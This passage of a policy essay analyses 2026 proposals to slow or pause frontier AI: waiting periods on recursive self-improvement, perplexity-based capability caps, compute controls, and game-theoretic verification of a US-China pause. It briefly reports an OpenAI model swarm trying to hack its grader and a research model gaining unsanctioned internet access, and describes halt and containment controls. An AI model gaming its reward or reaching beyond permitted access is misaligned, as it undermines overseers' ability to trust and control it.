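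This explains why Amodei wants to act now and did not in 2023, but it does not favour slowing over stopping, since researchers could keep studying today's models during a halt. He argues against a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he adds, "we would stop".

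### What changed between January and December

| 2026 | Amodei on slowing down | Amodei on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| January | Untenable, if the slowdown is substantial | Untenable |
| September | Necessary | Not what he proposes |
| November 30 | Necessary, and the law should require it | "Infeasible and undesirable" |
| December 6 | The more realistic outcome worldwide | Right if it is global, verifiable and includes China, but very unlikely |

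Amodei's view of slowing down changed most. In June he wanted the government to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he thought capabilities in general had to grow more slowly.

His view of stopping changed less than it seems. Six days after calling a pause undesirable, he wrote "yes, we should do it" about a global and verifiable one. The November essay was about pausing in general, and his worry about authoritarian states no longer applies if China stops too. His other two reasons apply to any pause, because even a worldwide one would delay the benefits of a technology he thinks people can build safely. He must therefore think the extra safety research would be worth the wait. According to The Express Tribune, he expects a global pause to give researchers at least another year or two. He also doubts that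 anyone could keep it in place for long.

He still opposes a pause by Anthropic alone or the United States alone, and relies on export controls to hold China back. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the outcome he considers more realistic, in which democracies would slow their own companies through strong regulation. Export controls, tighter security and action against *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's answers) would slow China enough to make this feasible. China would also slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. The two sides would agree on a few measures, such as incident hotlines.

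Amodei has softened only the premise about diplomacy in his January argument. He used to see no way of getting authoritarian countries to stop, but now he sees a small chance worth pursuing. According to 杨, he also supports an attempt by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to set up a global system of AI safety regulation during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Evaluators and waiting periods

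The September plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps can overlap, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone.

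Outsiders can't easily check a promise to slow down, because most of the work happens before a company releases anything. Evaluators with roughly the access of an employee could see whether the company was keeping its word, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Altman had promised the same kind of access in a reply to Amodei, quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), and in November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

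The waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei treats as a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters their data, and nobody needs to forbid that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor might build the next one, without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it.

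The wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. People would also have time to examine each model before it influenced the next. Anthropic's own 14-day version restricts only research on making future models more capable, so the company can still sell the new model or use it for safety research during the wait.

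Amodei also proposes, in a passage Lifland quotes, that governments should be able to block the release, internal use or even training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. They could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A company that couldn't make those improvements would have to wait until it could, so this part of pacing could turn into a pause. Lifland supports a power to block models, but he expects disputes about when to use it because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

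### A ceiling on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI may become, whereas a waiting period limits only how fast its capabilities grow. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

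The companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to promise this. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

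If enforced, this policy could be stricter than Amodei's. If every relevant country adopted a binding limit and nobody could demonstrate the required safeguards, progress at the frontier would stop until somebody could. That would be a global pause with a stated condition for ending it, even though the policy's sponsors present it as a way to keep building. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman has said pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

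Any such limit needs a measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of it. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and the text has *N* pieces, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the right piece of text a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means a better model, so a limit on capability would be expressed as a minimum perplexity.

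The measure shows the acceleration that alarmed Amodei. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well the company's models predict its own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's figures describe models just after pretraining. Developers then improve them through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and give them tools and more time to think.

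Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a company near the limit could make its model look weaker than it is by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. He warns that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models harder to measure. It could also make them less safe, because a model rewarded for success may learn to cheat, and the OpenAI swarm tried to hack its grader.

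These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI may not intend to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits would be based only partly on perplexity. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That criterion is closer to the actual danger, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

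### What the companies have done and what they must do

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its own work. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Work has resumed, so the September pause gave one company time to repair its containment but did little to slow the industry.

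Anthropic decided to delay pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its next model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. 杨 reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from core research and development to safety, alignment and monitoring, and has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

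The US government's main contribution is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence," so the title does not mean that the companies agreed to limit superintelligence as most researchers understand it. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

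All of these are promises, and none commits a company to a particular speed. Anthropic could end its waiting period at any time. Existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, impose some duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes promises in a framework binding, but only weakly, because the companies write the frameworks and can revise them.

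Governments have also shown that they can act more forcefully. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). These actions kept customers from using the models, which is different from preventing a company from training better ones.

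New laws could make parts of pacing compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors inside AI companies. They also report that the latest version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk.

### Can companies set their own pace?

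Dave Karpf, a professor who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that nobody should trust an industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public, which it did in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

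Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe penalties, but an evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such power. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside to apply for jobs at the company. He thinks the arrangement is more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

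Amodei wants governments to act rather than leave the matter to companies. In his September essay he called on them to require evaluators, and in the November one he asks for a law covering all five of his principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on RSI, and pacing. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies that comply to remain liable for the harm they cause. A rule that serves Anthropic's interests can still be a good one.

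But this reply depends on laws that do not exist yet. Until they do, the companies decide how much evaluators may see and how long to wait before using a new model, and Karpf's description is accurate. Bank supervisors also earn less than many of the people they supervise, but they can still be effective because a bank cannot send them away.

### Do the steps match the danger?

Others object that the measures are too small for the catastrophe Amodei describes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the view that competent work and moderate caution are enough to make the risk acceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the same of far more powerful ones without arguing for it. If alignment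 is still an unsolved scientific problem, good management will not be enough. Mowshowitz does support several of the proposals, including export controls and keeping companies' existing legal liability, so he objects mainly to the claim that they would make the danger very small.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but a waiting period would provide much less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which Lifland belongs to. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

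In these results, the total delay is only two to three times as long as the wait. At the ratio for the 60-day rule, gaining a full year would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. His figures come from the same group's modelling, so they do not independently confirm the others, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

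Amodei can reply that the waiting period is only a first step, and that his proposal lets an agency extend it substantially. A government that also blocked inadequately protected models could cause a much longer delay. This fairly defends the legislation he wants, but not what Anthropic has done so far. A company that expects catastrophic swarms within a year has not closed much of the gap by waiting 14 days before using each new model for research.

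### Does pacing let the race continue?

Häggström criticizes the aim as well as the numbers. If disaster were six model generations away, Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity only 84 more days, even if all capability research stopped during the waits. He objects that Amodei wants longer waits but will not adopt them unless competitors do. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports a strategy called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against.

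Anthropic answers that one company's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes this remark in his commentary on Amodei's September essay, although he doubts that Amodei's own measures address the danger either. Rivals would keep building, so a pause plausibly would change the front-runner. Anthropic's claim about deliberation is less convincing, because a leading company that gave up its business over the danger might well start the debate that Anthropic wants.

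Amodei prefers to influence rivals by competing with them, in what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates who join because of it tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still far too low. Competition for recruits may lead rivals to publish risk reports or admit evaluators. It is less likely to make them accept a long delay, because they would have to give up far more.

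The opposite worry is that even a slowdown would hand the lead to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it need not, because the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra chips work like extra researchers, so the United States could slow down and still catch up if China got ahead. Parrack considers how this could fail: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls might break down. The argument supports a slowdown more than a unilateral stop, because chips provide no advantage in research while their owners are forbidden to use them for it.

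## Could AI still be built under a ban? Chips, data and better algorithms

Parrack's argument depends on China having few AI chips. The scarcity of chips also matters for Amodei's January claim that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. If anyone could get both, a ban would fail even if every government signed it, but governments can restrict either one if it is hard to get.

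### Who has the chips

Very few companies help produce advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a handful of other American firms design most of them. TSMC makes them using ASML's machines, and three firms in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the high-speed memory. A government trying to cut off the supply would have to deal with perhaps a dozen companies.

Ownership is concentrated too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are on average half as powerful as those elsewhere. Most of the American share belongs to a few companies with huge data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

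China is unlikely to close the gap in AI chips soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because export controls keep its manufacturer from buying the machines that make the densest chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which so few countries can make these chips is getting shorter, but if Somala and Bye are right, it should last until at least the end of the decade.

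But a tenth of the world's computing power is still enough to train very large models. Huawei's output for 2026 has roughly the computing power of 750,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 40 days, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A chip shortage can therefore slow China's AI development without stopping it.

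Small groups have far less computing power, though many chips are outside the giant data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had counted just over 60 of these centres by July 2026, including some still under construction. Together they have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI computing power in use. The world total is therefore equivalent to about 44 million H100s, and inspectors who watched only the giant centres would miss nearly three quarters of it. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and governments can identify their owners.

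Chips are also smuggled across borders. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. That is only about 0.2% of the world total, but it would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the draft treaty would leave undeclared.

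Each year without an agreement adds to the computing power that a ban would have to cover. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). A country that has the chips can also put them to use quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre built in about four months.

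### What anyone can already download

Governments cannot restrict basic data and know-how the way they can restrict chips, because much of both is already public. Every year from 2019 to 2025, researchers published a new recipe for training language models and a new collection of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of these recipes and collections to measure how much each kind of improvement had helped. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years.

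The leading AI companies train their models on examples they pay experts to write and on practice tasks they build for reinforcement learning, and they keep most of the details secret. A newcomer with only public knowledge could build a good model, but would have to rediscover much of what makes the best ones better.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its finished numbers, called weights. These are more valuable than a training recipe because anyone can download the result of an expensive training run for free. They can then adapt the model cheaply or use its answers to train another, and no later treaty could recall the copies. But people cannot learn from the weights how the developer chose the data or fixed failures during training, and adapting a model is much easier than building a stronger one.

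Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for the nearest Chinese company. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so open-weight models are probably at least as far behind the frontier.

Followers learn from the leader, so a short lag does not mean that they could cover the same ground alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it would have less and less left to copy. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, they imply that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's ideas, a share that nobody has measured. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up 4.4 months after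 the leader stopped, so on these assumptions a shortage of chips delays it by more than seven months.

### How fast methods improve

Better algorithms are harder to control than chips or data. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by almost two-thirds each year.

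*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from prices instead. It finds that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these two results with Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. It also warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute where Scher works, estimates that the requirement halves every two months.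 That figure is based on the models that matched each level of capability with the least computing power, mostly after other models had already reached it. Later models can learn from stronger models' answers, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast anyone could reach a capability that no model has yet.

All these rates come from years in which developers also used much more compute each year, and a cap would end that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer on which today's language models rely, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger, so part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from the increase in compute. A later version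 of the same paper concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) allows for the same effect but leaves measuring it to future work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability is the product of training compute *T* and the quality of algorithms *A*, but better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. With *T* fixed, capability cannot exceed *T*². The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress would be limited in this way. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, they would look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

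In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the distortion is small in any case. He guesses that companies compare each new model with methods only a year or so old, and compute does not grow enormously in that time. In his invented example, an apparent threefold gain shrinks to 2.5-fold once he holds compute fixed.

A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. Much of the public progress that Patel and Han measured came from choosing data better, which people can test in small experiments. Automated researchers could run many of these experiments.

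### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining

The newest evidence is the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of 13 OpenAI models. *Pretraining loss*, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is where METR's sevenfold figure comes from.

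The change in scores reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. If better methods had caused all of it, a cap on compute would be far weaker than the older estimates imply. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it already had.

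This fits the record before the jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this.

If gw is right, part of the jump came from larger training runs, and a cap would have prevented that part. The episode would also be a small example of an *overhang*, in which unused chips or ideas build up and then allow a sudden advance. Karnofsky feared a similar advance after a ban on large training runs that let companies keep improving chips and algorithms.

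Pretraining loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A cap would have to count the compute used in every stage of training.

Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices did not speed up when improvement in the loss did. To explain the gap, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use long answers. Forecasts should therefore not treat the sevenfold figure as a rate of algorithmic progress.

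### What a fixed cap buys

Suppose a treaty limits the compute used in each training run, and better methods cut the compute needed for any capability to a third each year. After five years, a run at the limit could do what takes 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute today. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow capabilities that now need about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Finke accepts that such a limit would not pause AI development by itself.

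Limits on research would lower the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The 44-fold gain that Patel and Han found comes to about 1.9-fold a year, which is a reasonable guess for what people could achieve with small, public experiments. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 25-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. At Davidson's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 98-fold.

The same arithmetic shows how long a small group would have to wait. If a capability needs *C* operations today, the group can afford *c*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

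ln(*C*/*c*)/ln *r*.

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but suppose it would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. The two budgets in the table are the draft treaty's upper and lower limits on training runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective compute after five years | Wait with 10²⁴ FLOP | Wait with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3.7 times | 26 years | 44 years |
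| 1.9-fold | 25 times | 11 years | 18 years |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 6 years | 10 years |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times | 3 years | 5 years |

The top row uses an invented rate of progress for a research ban that mostly works. Even at that rate, the group's wait eventually ends, because its budget stays the same while the requirement shrinks by a constant proportion every year. A cap could exclude small groups for ever only if progress stopped before the requirement fell to their budget, as it does in the extreme case where capability stalls at *T*².

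The delay depends less on the assumed 10²⁷ FLOP than on the rate of progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a group with 10²⁴ FLOP would wait six years, or four if superintelligence needed only 10²⁶. Even at 10²⁷, the wait would fall to three years if the group's computing power also grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with the world's. A treaty that capped training but let chip production continue could therefore provide only half the delay.

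Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. To offset five years in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in three days, so enforcing the treaty would mean monitoring computers that a small business could own. This is the best technical argument for limiting research as well as compute, though there are objections to doing so.

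### Training spread over many sites

People who cannot get one large cluster might try to combine many small ones. The training run would still be illegal if it exceeded a limit on total operations, but it could be harder to find. Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when developers divide the work among several cloud providers.

The main technical obstacle is communication, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates is about two terabytes. A link inside a data centre, at 400 gigabits a second, can carry that in 40 seconds, while a home connection at 100 megabits a second would take almost two days.

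Engineers can reduce the problem by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though only for small models. A year later the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is more than the draft treaty would allow without permission but about 17,000 times less than the 10²⁷ in the example. Both experiments are now old, so they show only a lower limit on what is possible.

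Home computers look like a distant threat. If a gaming card averaged 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, a twentieth of an H100's top speed, performing 10²⁷ operations in a year would take about 630,000 cards running day and night. Each card could hold less than a fiftieth of a trillion-parameter model, so the owners would also have to split every copy of the model among many homes. So many people probably couldn't keep that secret. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, however, about 2,600 cards would be enough after five years, and a small company could buy those and put them in one building. If efficiency grew 1.9-fold a year instead, the company would still need about 26,000.

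A government with several hidden sites and fast private cables between them would find this much easier. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft treaty's upper limit, so a hundred such clusters working together at half efficiency could reach it in about two weeks. The same clusters would need about 40 years to reach 10²⁷. Spreading out the work can therefore get around a limit set well below the danger point, but a dangerous run would still need a very large number of chips, which somebody would have to make, buy and power.

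### Which kind of inevitability is left

None of this refutes the claim that somebody will *eventually* build advanced AI. Published data and models will stay public, and if methods keep improving, any fixed limit on compute will stop working at some point. A permanent ban would have to keep getting stricter or hold back research itself.

Whether AI will arrive soon depends on who is building it. The United States clearly has the chips, and China probably has enough to follow, so a shortage of inputs will not stop either of them in the next few years. Amodei's premise about rival countries is technically sound, but it shows only that these two governments could continue if they wanted to.

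The weakest claim is that small groups would soon build superintelligence if the great powers stopped. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a group limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would wait about six years in the example, and longer if a halt at the frontier left it with nobody to copy. The wait could be three years or less if the true rate is tenfold or if existing models take over the research, and open-weight models would give every group a better starting point. On balance, the technical evidence suggests that a pause of several years is possible if the United States and China both want one and keep control of the chips.

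## Could rival states verify and enforce a pause?

A pause of several years would depend on the United States and China stopping together. Each would have to believe that the other had stopped, because a government that paused while its rival carried on in secret could lose its lead without knowing it. How much checking they would need depends on how much each could gain by cheating.

### When cheating pays

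Rivals who would both pause if they trusted each other are in a *stag hunt*, a game named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but may each run off after a hare. If winning is worth so much that each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both would still be better off if neither cheated, but trust alone cannot stop them from cheating.

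Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives the payoffs from explicit beliefs about AI. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling what happens afterwards is worth another 4. The two countries share that control equally if both pause or both race, but one that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, and they give the country choosing the row these payoffs:

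| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country that pauses along with its rival has a 90% chance of a benefit of 3, minus a loss of 0.2, for an expected value of 2.5. If it cheats and advances while its rival pauses, it has an 80% chance of a benefit of 5, minus a loss of 0.8, for an expected value of 3.2. Advancing is better for each country whether its rival pauses or advances, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Without an agreement, both countries race and get 1.0.

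If governments think the risk from a lone project is above 34%, cheating is worth less than 2.5 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At 40%, cheating is worth 2.2, and a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If winning control were worth less than 2 instead of 4, pausing would be better whatever the rival did.

A government's fear of its own AI favours restraint, but fear of only its rival's AI discourages it, because waiting while the rival advances looks worse and the gain from cheating is no smaller.

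### How long a country has to respond

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's own researchers move it forward at a speed *a*. By copying the leader, it also closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month, so its total speed is *a* + δ*G*. Once the leader stops, copying slows as *G* shrinks. If copying starts out *u* times as fast as its own research, the time it needs to catch up is its lag multiplied by

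(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, *u* is 4 and the follower needs about twelve months to close a six-month lag. The leader therefore has about twelve months to discover the cheating, minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable within that window. Suppose that inspectors would find proof of cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month. Their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they succeed, the other country resumes development and the cheat ends up in a race, worth 1.0. If they fail, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating is no better than honest restraint once

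*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*,

where 2.2 is how much better successful cheating is than a race, and 1.5 is how much better a mutual pause is. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

Each country must also gain enough from a pause to accept the monitoring. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Before that reduction, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" when the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by no more than the pause raises it. With these numbers, that requires a window of at least 6.9 months.

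The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A secret programme launched two years into the pause would have 16 times as many chips as one launched at the start, and would work four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. At month 18.9, it drops below 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but only by making sacrifices they would refuse to make.

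That date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower gets 41% of its progress from copying, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
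| Both sides do equal safety research and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the effect is much more reliable, and it is a problem for long pauses such as the one in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the two countries pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

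In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the treaty also stopped countries from adding chips, that time would stay at 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its members limit chip production, and keeping the catch-up time from shrinking is a strong reason to do so from the beginning.

The model is too lenient about cheating in one respect, because it requires only enough monitoring to make cheating not worth the risk. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have a 32% chance of catching cheating in time, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one in ten would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. The model is too strict in another respect, because it assumes that a country loses its strategic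 position as soon as its rival passes the frontier frozen by the pause. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach AI better than the top human experts before the follower did.

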